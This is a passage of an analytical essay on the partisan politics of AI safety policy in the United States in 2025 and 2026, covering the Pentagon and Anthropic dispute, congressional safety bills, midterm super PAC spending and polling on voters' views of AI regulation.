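The dispute between Hegseth and Amodei was about military use of Anthropic's models. It did not concern the company's testing of its models for help with biological weapons, or a law on dangerous models. The dispute overlaps with AI safety because autonomous weapons raise the question of human control, but surveillance of Americans is mainly a matter of civil liberties.

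The Trump administration remained open to catastrophic-risk policy despite its hostility to Anthropic. Officials continued to discuss working with the company on its Mythos model, and in June Trump responded to Mythos by signing an order on testing models for dangerous cyber capabilities.

The separation was incomplete, since Collin Burns had lost his job at the government's testing centre partly because he used to work at Anthropic. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November a Trump-aligned think tank cited Anthropic's own warnings about the threat from advanced AI to support the Pentagon against the company.

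Anthropic also had allies on the right. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from the libertarian Cato Institute, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, and a group of Catholic theologians and ethicists. Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI action plan, joined one of the briefs. Some of these supporters oppose most AI regulation. They were defending a company's right to refuse a contract, so their briefs do not show that they support AI safety laws.

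### Conservatives who want limits on AI

Many conservatives worry about AI for reasons unrelated to effective altruism. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, is the most prominent. In 2023 he and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI. An October 2025 National Review article, reposted as Point of View's *AI Threat to Children*, describes Hawley's investigation of Meta's chatbots and his warnings about jobs and human dignity. It also describes his bills with Democrats to let people sue AI companies and to create a federal programme for evaluating AI risks.

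The same article credits Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, with leading the fight against the ban on state AI laws. She talked about sexual images of children and the copying of artists' voices. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative think tank, objected to machines that pose as friends, therapists or priests. In May 2025 two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, came closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers. In a letter to Trump, they supported American AI but warned against building machines that are smarter than people and that nobody could control.

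Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, has attacked the AI companies on his *War Room* programme for years and opposed the ban on state laws. He wants strict limits on AI but has shown no loyalty to Anthropic, the company most associated with AI safety. When Michael attacked Anthropic in November as its shares were falling, Bannon objected only to the timing.

Elon Musk doesn't fit either party's account of AI safety's supporters well. He gave $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, signed a letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and supported a California safety bill in 2024 that many technology companies opposed. That same year he became Trump's largest donor. But he also campaigned against "woke" guardrails, which gave Republicans mixed messages about what safety meant.

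The widest coalition formed in October 2025 around a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it, as did Susan Rice, who had held senior posts under Obama and Biden. Other signatories included the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the head of the National Association of Evangelicals, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatures show that worry about losing control of AI is not limited to Democrats. But signing a statement requires little commitment, and most of the famous signatories had no vote in Congress.

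### Outreach to Republicans

Some AI safety advocates set out to win conservatives over. In November 2024, days after Trump's election, employees of AE Studio, a company that works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), published "Making a conservative case for alignment" on LessWrong. Their survey had found that fewer than 2 percent of the effective altruists and alignment researchers who answered were conservatives. They argued that keeping humanity from losing power to machines is conservative in the most basic sense, and that the United States would need safe AI to beat China. They had already been presenting these ideas to Republican lawmakers.

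Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican communications strategist, heads the Alliance for Secure AI, which makes a similar case. Anthropic tried as well, appointing Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board two weeks before the company's break with Trump.

There is little clear evidence that this outreach converted any Republicans. Hawley proposed licensing a year before the AE Studio essay, and Blackburn's reasons had little to do with alignment. After Alstott testified to a Senate panel in 2023, Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator, said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests he was already frightened. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not respond when the Washington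 Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

Outreach may work without changing anyone's views. A senator who already worries about chatbots and children still needs someone to draft a bill on dangerous models, and a fellow in the office can do that. The placements in Republican offices are therefore more promising evidence than the essay, though nobody has measured what they achieved.

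### Cause or ammunition?

The ties seem mostly to have given an argument to people who were already opposed. Sacks objected to state regulation and Hegseth to limits on military use, and neither objection depended on how Anthropic's employees voted. The timing also supports this. Anthropic's investors and former Biden officials were publicly known in July 2025, when the Pentagon gave the company a large agreement. They were the same in February 2026, when Trump called it radical, but by then Anthropic had refused a demand.

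OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also donated to Democrats, and Open Philanthropy had funded the company. Yet Altman stood beside Trump at the White House the day after the 2025 inauguration to announce a huge investment in data centres. The administration was evidently willing to overlook Democratic ties in a company that shared its goals.

The same comparison suggests that the ties, or the bad feeling around them, made the punishment worse. Hours after Trump's post about Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said that it ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, although OpenAI accepted the "all lawful" wording that Anthropic had rejected. If the Pentagon could accept those principles in an OpenAI contract, the difference in wording hardly explains why it tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor.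 One explanation is retaliation, as Lin found, and another may be Anthropic's reputation as a left-wing company.

The ties could also have mattered indirectly. Matheny and Alstott had worked in the Biden White House, which made an executive order an easier route for them than for strangers. If Republicans then resisted reporting rules because Biden had issued them, the advocates' connections contributed to the resistance even if no Republican had heard of RAND's role. To show that the ties themselves put anyone off, we would need to find Republicans who favoured a safety rule and stopped supporting it after learning who had paid for the research. The public record shows no such change of mind by Sacks, Hegseth or Trump.

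## How politicians and campaigns have lined up

A law that outlasts the Trump administration has to come from Congress, where the parties began by working on AI together. In 2024 the leaders of both parties in the House appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, which published a 253-page report with 85 recommendations at the end of the year. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, told NOTUS that all 24 members had co-sponsored the recommendations. The recommendations were not binding, so members risked little by agreeing to them. But House Republicans worked with Democrats even though Biden had already signed his AI order when the task force began.

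Democratic and Republican officials disagreed about regulating AI before Biden acted. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 500 elected officials from towns, cities and counties in spring 2022, and about 500 again a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

| Agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
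|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Partisan gap | 32 points | 16 points |

The gap in 2022 cannot have been a reaction to an order that Biden signed in October 2023. The gap then halved while public attention to AI was rising quickly, which counts against the idea that attention always divides the parties. Democrats and Republicans also expected similar risks and benefits from AI and differed mainly over what the government should do about them. That fits an explanation based on principle better than one based on party cues.

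The survey is limited as evidence about catastrophic-risk policy because its respondents were local officials, who do not write federal law. Its most relevant policy question was also about rules to make AI systems "safe, robust, and fair", which combined safety with fairness, a goal that many Republicans associate with the left.

### The NOTUS count

In June 2026 a NOTUS reporter tried to classify every member of Congress by their public statements and bills. She found enough material on 256 of the 535 members and classified them as positive about AI, critical of it, or mixed. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive and fewer than 15 percent were critical. Nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were critical and fewer than 15 percent were positive.

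The reporter called her method subjective. She emailed all the members to ask whether they agreed with their category, and 48 gave interviews or sent statements. Staff for several Democrats objected to the word "critical", and she moved about a dozen of them to "mixed". One was Dave Min of California, who had warned that AI could lead to "a revolution on our hands" but now also praised its innovations. Without those changes, the critical share of Democrats would have been about 9 points higher. But the count leaves out more than half of Congress. Members who have said little about AI probably hold weaker views, so the count may exaggerate how far apart the parties are.

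A more serious problem for our purposes is that the count measures attitudes to AI in general. A member could be counted as "critical" for sponsoring a bill to protect state AI laws or for worrying about privacy, and as "positive" for wanting faster permits for data centres. A Republican who wants both more data centres and independent audits of the most powerful models does not fit well in any category. None of the Republicans the reporter spoke to opposed all regulation.

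Members of Congress gave different reasons for the split. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said Trump's hands-off approach had set Congress back, and Vince Fong, a California Republican, called the president's leadership on AI "critical". Both comments suggest that Republicans in Congress were following Trump. But Tom McClintock, another California Republican, was applying a long-standing conservative principle to AI when he wrote "The less government is involved in this, the better".

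### Votes on state laws

In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws that House Republicans had put into their tax and spending bill. The margin overstates how much they agreed about AI. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the effort to keep a version of the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. The vote was also about whether states could regulate AI, and a senator could support that without wanting any particular safety rule.

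Republican leaders tried again within months. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reports that Trump urged House Republicans that November to add the ban to the annual defence bill or pass it separately. He complained that states were putting "DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion) into AI models, so the "woke AI" dispute had become an argument against state laws in general. The attempt failed, and in December he signed his order against state AI laws. It exempted laws that protect children, which many conservatives wanted to keep.

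Democratic leaders were slow to take the other side. In December 2025, two years after Biden's order, Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, still had no public position on preemption, meaning a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. He avoided taking one because the matter "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet," according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). If early safety advocates had settled the Democrats' position, we would expect Jeffries to have had one sooner.

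Some of the state laws at stake deal with catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety protocols and report critical incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act is very similar. Democrats wrote both laws and could have passed either one without Republican votes, so we can learn little from them about whether Republicans would accept such rules.

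The sponsors of similar bills in other states are more informative. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* counts nine state bills on the transparency of AI developers. Democrats proposed four, Republicans four, and one had sponsors from both parties. If the nine include the California and New York bills, Republicans proposed four of the other seven and Democrats two. Any legislator can introduce a bill, so these numbers do not show that Republican legislatures would pass one. But Republicans would be unlikely to propose so many if they thought of developer transparency as a Democratic cause.

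### Safety bills in Congress

Members of both parties have also proposed federal rules on dangerous AI systems. The descriptions below come from Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Developers need federal approval before they deploy an advanced model, or pay $1 million a day |
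| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Developers report incidents and undergo independent audits, and the government can halt a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley (R), Chris Murphy (D) | Victims can sue over hacking by AI agents, which are systems that act on their own |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D) | Companies must be able to shut their systems down, and the government can order them to |
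| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Nobody may release superintelligence, and advanced development pauses until a federal safety agency exists |

Republicans have sponsored strict bills as well as mild ones. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is stricter than Biden's order because it would let the Energy Department stop a company from deploying a model. Dean Ball, a co-author of Trump's action plan, called this "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The bill would also have officials study when AI systems might become superintelligent and recommend how to prevent that, possibly by nationalising the systems.

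Still, Hawley is one senator, and the FRONTIER Act had only 11 co-sponsors by November 2026. A bill can have sponsors from both parties even if neither party's leaders plan to bring it to a vote. NOTUS apparently described the FRONTIER Act soon after its introduction in June. It reported that the bill would also stop states from regulating AI developers, and doubted that it could win much support from either party.

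The bills and the NOTUS count suggest that Congress has divided more over the AI industry than over catastrophic risk. Party leaders usually decide which bills reach a vote, and a Republican leader who sees AI mainly as an industry to promote has little reason to schedule the FRONTIER Act, even if many Republican members would vote for it.

### Trump and the September accord

Trump has accepted more oversight of AI since 2025, as long as it is voluntary. In March 2026 the White House gave Congress a framework for AI legislation. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the White House asked Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. None of those goals concerns catastrophic risk. Three months later Trump signed his order on voluntary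 testing for dangerous cyber capabilities.

In September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It calls for internal and external auditors to assess the companies' safety and leaves room for later regulation. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing" by the industry. At an event with technology executives that month, he said the race with China would have a winner and a loser and that he wanted to keep the American lead (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, NPR).

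Dario Amodei signed the accord seven months after Trump called Anthropic a radical left company, so that quarrel did not prevent an agreement on safety. The accord also narrows the dispute between Trump and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. Both want outsiders to audit AI companies, but they disagree about whether the law should require it. That disagreement is still large, because a company can abandon a voluntary audit when the results threaten a profitable product.

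### The midterm results

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. They went from 47 seats to 56 in the Senate, and by early December they had 260 of the 435 House seats, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Republicans were expected to win two undecided Louisiana seats in runoffs on December 12. Democrats won 56 percent of the House vote to the Republicans' 42. NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026) dates the last comparable margin to the years after Watergate.

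AI was not the main reason Democrats won their House majority. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) attributes the result to anger over high prices and the war with Iran, and to concern about corruption. The Democrats' plans for their first 100 days focus on living costs and investigating the administration.

Voters have been clearer about data centres. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, says that people in 10 states voted on more than 40 local measures and chose limits in all but one. NOTUS found that most voters in both parties opposed data centres near them. Trahan takes the local votes as a demand for AI rules in general, but someone can vote against a data centre because of noise, water use or electricity bills without having any opinion on catastrophic risk.

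That shared dislike has reached Congress. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would protect households from some of the costs of powering data centres. The West Virginia Republican Shelley Moore Capito and others introduced it. Safety advocates may want to present their proposals as part of the data-centre backlash, which would bring them supporters in both parties, but those supporters could lose interest once their electricity bills were protected.

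### Where the campaign money went

Two networks of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections) tried to influence how the new Congress would regulate AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, whose donors include Amodei and other supporters of AI safety, wants stronger safeguards.

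| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Committee for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Committee for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The totals and results come from NDTV Profit, which published them in the week of the election. The win rates combine both parties' candidates.

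Both networks supported Democrats and Republicans. According to a running tally in Molly White's newsletter, Citation Needed, Leading the Future had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans and $7.2 million supporting Democrats by about July. It had also spent nothing opposing Republicans and $8 million opposing Democrats, nearly all of it against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, in a New York City primary.

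Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, almost a quarter of its total. The other candidates it backed included Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican with a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. It also spent about $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican. He lost to Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who had written Colorado's AI law.

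The networks mostly presented their candidates as loyal partisans. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that Leading the Future's committee for Democrats ran an advertisement saying Ben McAdams of Utah had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement. An advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, called him a "MAGA warrior". Such messages were not about AI, so they are unlikely to have taught voters which party supports regulating it. A smaller conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, did link regulation to a party. In Kansas, where its candidate lost, it praised AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two of the country's best-known left-wing politicians, would try to regulate it "for their benefit".

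### Why the win rates mislead

Leading the Future's candidates won about 85 percent of their races and Public First's won 59 percent. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so the difference does not mean that voters preferred opponents of regulation. If a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 97 percent chance of winning and 8 who each have a 50 percent chance, on average about 43 of the 48 will win, or 89 percent, even if the group's money has no effect.

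White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy. Modest donations to near-certain winners can buy or reward loyalty, and they make a group look powerful. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated shortly before the election that only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races.

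Defeats are no easier to interpret. Most of the Republicans whom AI groups on either side had backed in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune count cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). But Republicans lost nearly everywhere that year, so these defeats are little evidence of how AI affected the vote. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost a heavily Republican state, so the nickname may have hurt her, but nine Republican Senate seats changed hands that night or soon after.

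Bores lost his primary as well, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear victory for opponents of regulation. Leading the Future also lost some support over the race. After protests by OpenAI employees, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, later said he would not give again.

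The money doesn't guarantee a politician's agreement either. McAdams, one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, now wants federal guardrails. Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, received more than $2 million in supportive advertising and then supported state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. But a group that wants to stop a bill needs only a few friendly legislators who are in a position to block it, and Leading the Future has supported dozens of candidates who won.

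So far, this spending only partly fits the coalition theory of Bawn and colleagues. Organised groups are spending money to influence AI policy, but the two largest networks spend on both parties. If donors like Conway keep leaving and safety donors start giving mainly to Democrats, the money could begin to push the parties further apart.

### An opening for safety law, or an issue with a party

Democrats disagree, at least in emphasis, about what their victory means. Trahan presents it as a chance to turn "the emerging bipartisan consensus on catastrophic risk into law." Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. Their optimism has a practical basis because Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach a vote, so the FRONTIER Act no longer needs the approval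 of Republican leaders who preferred to promote innovation.

Some Democratic strategists value AI as an issue because it separates the parties. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, spent $6.5 million in the midterms on candidates who wanted more AI regulation. One of its founders, Rob Flaherty, who ran digital strategy in Biden's White House, said voters did not know which party to trust on AI when the campaign began, but that Trump's opposition to regulation had since given Democrats the lead. His co-founder, Karthik Ganapathy, said of the Republicans, "I'd rather be us than them." Riccardi reports in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* that a growing number of party leaders see AI as a point of stark contrast with Trump.

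These strategists have an interest in saying so, since their group works for Democrats on this issue. But if they are right, their account bears on who caused the split. Flaherty credits Trump with giving the issue to the Democrats and does not mention effective altruists, Biden's order or anyone else who took up the issue early.

The two views lead to different choices about a bill. A Democrat who wants a safety law should accept changes that bring in Republican senators and share the credit with them, while one who wants to run on AI in 2028 may prefer a stronger bill that Republicans block. Frances Lee's argument about shared credit implies that Republicans are tempted to withhold their votes, because a law passed by a Democratic Congress could help the Democrats even if Republicans voted for it.

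Some Republicans, however, have moved away from Trump on AI, including Donalds and, most prominently, Florida's outgoing governor, Ron DeSantis, who may run for president in 2028. David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, told the same conference that voters of both parties support regulation. A Republican nominee who also supported it could remove the Democrats' advantage, much as Cameron removed Labour's on climate.

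The election made AI safety's supporters in Congress more Democratic. Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will both join the House as Democrats. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who won Michigan's Senate seat, wants to ban superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable AI systems. No Republican with a similar record on AI law is known to have entered Congress with them. If these new members become the best-known voices for AI safety, Republican voters will hear about it mostly from Democrats, as they did about climate change.

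### What the new Congress can pass

Even after their largest victory in decades, Democrats have only 56 senators and need at least 4 Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to pass most laws. If Trump vetoes a bill, they need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override him. That would take at least 11 Republican senators and 30 Republican representatives, assuming every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI rules, correctly cited the 60-vote rule when he argued that anyone serious about AI regulation should build a broad coalition.

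Trump's intentions are unclear. Before the election he said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026), but on November 20 he said he might work with Democrats on healthcare. Sanders told McQue that Trump could still be persuaded on AI safety, partly because "he changes his mind every day." If so, he could also withdraw his support for a bill before it reached him.

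In early December, AP found no consensus among Democrats on which proposals should go into a final AI bill, on preemption of state laws, or on whether the Senate needs a new AI committee. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats fit their proposals to the White House's March framework, but he doubted that such a bill would satisfy Democratic voters.

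The most obvious trade is for Democrats to accept federal preemption of state AI laws, which AI companies and many Republicans want, in return for mandatory audits and incident reports. But Democrats would have to give up stronger state rules, such as an Illinois law requiring annual independent safety audits, for a federal law that a hostile administration could enforce weakly.

The revised FRONTIER Act will be an early test of whether cooperation survives the election. Trahan wants to give independent evaluators embedded access to the largest AI developers, require reports of near misses, and let the government order a developer to fix or pause a model if the developer has not done enough about catastrophic risk. She says the original bill was the best its supporters could have hoped for from a Republican Congress. Obernolte and the other Republican sponsors agreed to that version, and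 a stronger bill will be of little use in the Senate if they stop supporting it.

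## What surveys show about voters

Obernolte and the other Republican sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to judge how their own voters would react to a stronger bill. Most Republican voters, like most Democrats, are wary of AI and tell pollsters they want strict rules for it. But the gap between the parties ranges from zero to nearly 70 points depending on the question, and it has changed direction on the question pollsters have asked for the longest time.

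### A gap that changed direction

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the percentages who were more concerned (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

| Year | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Partisan gap (points) | Since the previous survey |
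|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 45 | −14 | |
| 2022 | 31 | 45 | −14 | |
| 2023 | 46 | 59 | −13 | ChatGPT came into wide use |
| 2024 | 46 | 55 | −9 | Biden signed his AI order |
| 2025 | 51 | 50 | +1 | Trump won the election and revoked the order |
| 2026 | 56 | 49 | +7 | Trump signed his order against state AI laws |

Between 2022 and 2023, as AI got far more attention, concern rose by 15 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans, so the gap hardly changed. The parties moved apart between 2023 and 2026, when concern rose by 10 points among Democrats and fell by 10 among Republicans, so each party accounts for half of that change in the gap. Since 2021, however, Republicans have also become slightly more concerned, and Democrats have overtaken them because Democratic concern rose by 25 points.

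The share of Republicans who were more excited than concerned about AI barely changed between 2023 and 2026, rising from 9 to 10 percent. The share who were equally excited and concerned rose from 31 to 40 percent.

Concern about AI rose among liberal Democrats from 45 percent in 2023 to 63 percent in 2026, while it fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. It did not change significantly among moderates in either party, conservative Democrats, or liberal Republicans. A December 2025 Fox News poll found a similar rise among liberals, whose worry about AI had increased by 13 points in two years, compared with 7 points among all voters. Either party cues or disagreement on principle could produce this pattern.

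The partisan gap also reversed in a second survey series, over a shorter period. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in late 2024. By summer 2026, 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans did. Overall confidence barely changed, so the national figure alone doesn't show the reversal. The survey used online volunteers instead of a random sample, so its exact percentages are less reliable than Pew's.

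### Biden, Trump and the timing

Some of the yearly changes in Pew's series could be due to chance. The 2025 survey had 5,023 respondents, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). If about 2,300 of them belonged to each party, chance alone could easily change the gap by up to 4 points between two surveys of that size, and weighting the answers adds somewhat to the uncertainty. The 4-point change between 2023 and 2024 may therefore be chance. The 10-point change in the following year is much too large to dismiss as chance, and the 6-point change after that is probably real.

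Biden signed his order between Pew's 2023 and August 2024 surveys. If the order had made worry about AI look like a Democratic attitude, Republican concern should have fallen between them. It fell by 4 points, while Democratic concern stayed the same. The biggest change came between August 2024 and June 2025, when Trump won the election, repealed the order and appeared at the White House with AI executives. Republican concern fell by another 5 points and Democratic concern rose by 5. Over the next year, Democratic concern rose by 5 more points, while Republican concern fell by only 1.

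This shift looks more like a reaction to Trump than to Biden, and it resembles the rise in Democratic worry about climate change after 2017. It fits less well with the idea that early safety advocates put Republicans off, because the advocates' ties to Democrats were already public when Republicans were still the more worried party.

The timing does not prove that Trump caused the change, because much else happened at the same time. Companies proposed data centres in more places, and executives warned that AI would eliminate jobs. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of employed adults who used AI for work rose from 32 to 44 percent. Any of these developments could have made Democrats more worried. They could also have decided that the same technology was more dangerous under an administration that did not want to regulate it, which would be a judgement about policy and not just party loyalty.

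People also change parties. Suppose 59 of 100 Republicans and 46 of 100 Democrats are concerned about AI. If ten of the concerned Republicans became Democrats, 54 percent of the remaining Republicans and 51 percent of the Democrats would be concerned. The gap would shrink from −13 to about −3 without anyone changing their mind about AI. This example is extreme, since one Republican in ten would have to leave and all of them would have to be concerned, but smaller movements could account for part of the change.

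### Pace, human control and regulation

Pew's question is about AI in daily life, which could mean chatbots, job applications or fake videos. Other polls cover topics closer to catastrophic risk. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults conducted from September 24 to 28, 2026, by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly, a gap of 22 points.

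Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers when AP-NORC asked how important it was for the government to keep AI under human control. About 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The two groups also agreed about protecting workers, but Democrats cared more about the environment, and Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China.

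The agreement on human control is encouraging for safety advocates, but people easily agree with a goal when the question mentions no downsides. The parties differed more on whether AI is moving too fast, perhaps because saying so comes closer to endorsing a slowdown, which Trump opposes.

The gap between the parties varies widely across questions about regulation. In April 2025 Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found that 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans wanted strict government regulation of AI. They concluded that the parties agreed, because party had no significant effect after they adjusted for ideology, age, income and other characteristics. But most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, so adjusting for ideology removes much of what people mean by a party divide.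 Even without the adjustment, the gap of 12 points is small for a question about regulating business. In the same survey, 60 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity.

The question closest to a catastrophic-risk policy comes from a January 2025 poll of 1,228 people by the AI Policy Institute, which wants stricter AI rules. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 74 percent of each party preferred requiring safety measures for advanced models and approval from a government board that checks whether companies have prepared for extreme risks. Asked to choose between banning the development of more powerful AI and having no regulation at all, 47 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans preferred the ban.

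In the same poll, 63 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans supported Congress giving the AI Safety Institute a legal basis. This was a much milder proposal than the approval board, because the institute could not stop a company from releasing a model. Republicans may have been less keen because the institute was a real agency created under Biden, while the board was hypothetical. Or they may not have known what the institute did, since many people in both parties were unsure.

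The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said in June and July 2026 that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Only 9 percent of Republicans and 8 percent of Democrats said there was too much regulation. Most of the 22-point gap came from people who said the government was doing about the right amount, an answer chosen by 31 percent of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats. Some of those Republicans may have been expressing confidence in Trump's administration rather than opposition to rules.

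Rutgers asked people to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation, without mentioning the government's record. Sixty-two percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans chose strict regulation, a gap of only 5 points.

### Safety first, but not the same view of Trump

*Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online survey that asked 1,007 likely voters about both AI safety and the president, so their views on the two can be compared. The survey ran on September 15 and 16, 2026. The document names neither a sponsor nor a polling firm, so readers cannot tell whether whoever paid for it had an interest in the result.

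| Answer | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise safety over innovation in AI | 80 | 73 | 7 |
| Think Trump puts innovation first | 63 | 42 | 21 |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | 86 | 18 | 68 |
| Disapprove of Trump's performance as president | 95 | 23 | 72 |

The gap over Trump's handling of AI is about ten times the gap over safety, and nearly as large as the gap over Trump himself. The same voters answered all four questions, so a difference between samples cannot explain this. Many Democrats were probably expressing their general opinion of Trump when they judged his AI policy. If roughly 350 respondents belonged to each party, the 7-point gap over safety has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true difference could be tiny.

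Among Republicans, 77 percent approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI, and 42 percent had no opinion on it. Since 73 percent of Republicans wanted safety first and 42 percent thought Trump put innovation first, at least 15 percent must have held both views. These voters would be a natural audience for a Republican senator who wanted mandatory audits, though many might also accept Trump's word that voluntary audits were enough.

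Trust in the government's ability to regulate AI also varies with which party holds the presidency. In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, Pew Research Center found that 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were a third of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats. Most respondents were probably thinking about who would be in charge, so these results don't show that Republicans like AI regulation more than Democrats do.

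### Jobs and data centres

Expectations about jobs have changed in the same direction as answers to Pew's main question. In 2024, 58 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. By 2026 the figures were 75 and 68 percent, so almost all the change came from Democrats. Annenberg asked in 2026 whether AI's effect on employment over ten years would be positive or negative and found a wider gap, with 66 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans expecting a negative effect.

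Opposition to data centres has grown quickly in both parties. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of Democrats who opposed new ones in their area rose from 57 percent in February–March 2026 to 69 percent in June–July. Among Republicans it rose from 39 to 54 percent, so the gap between the parties narrowed slightly. More than 90 percent of the people in the second survey had also answered the first, so a change in who took part is unlikely to explain the shift.

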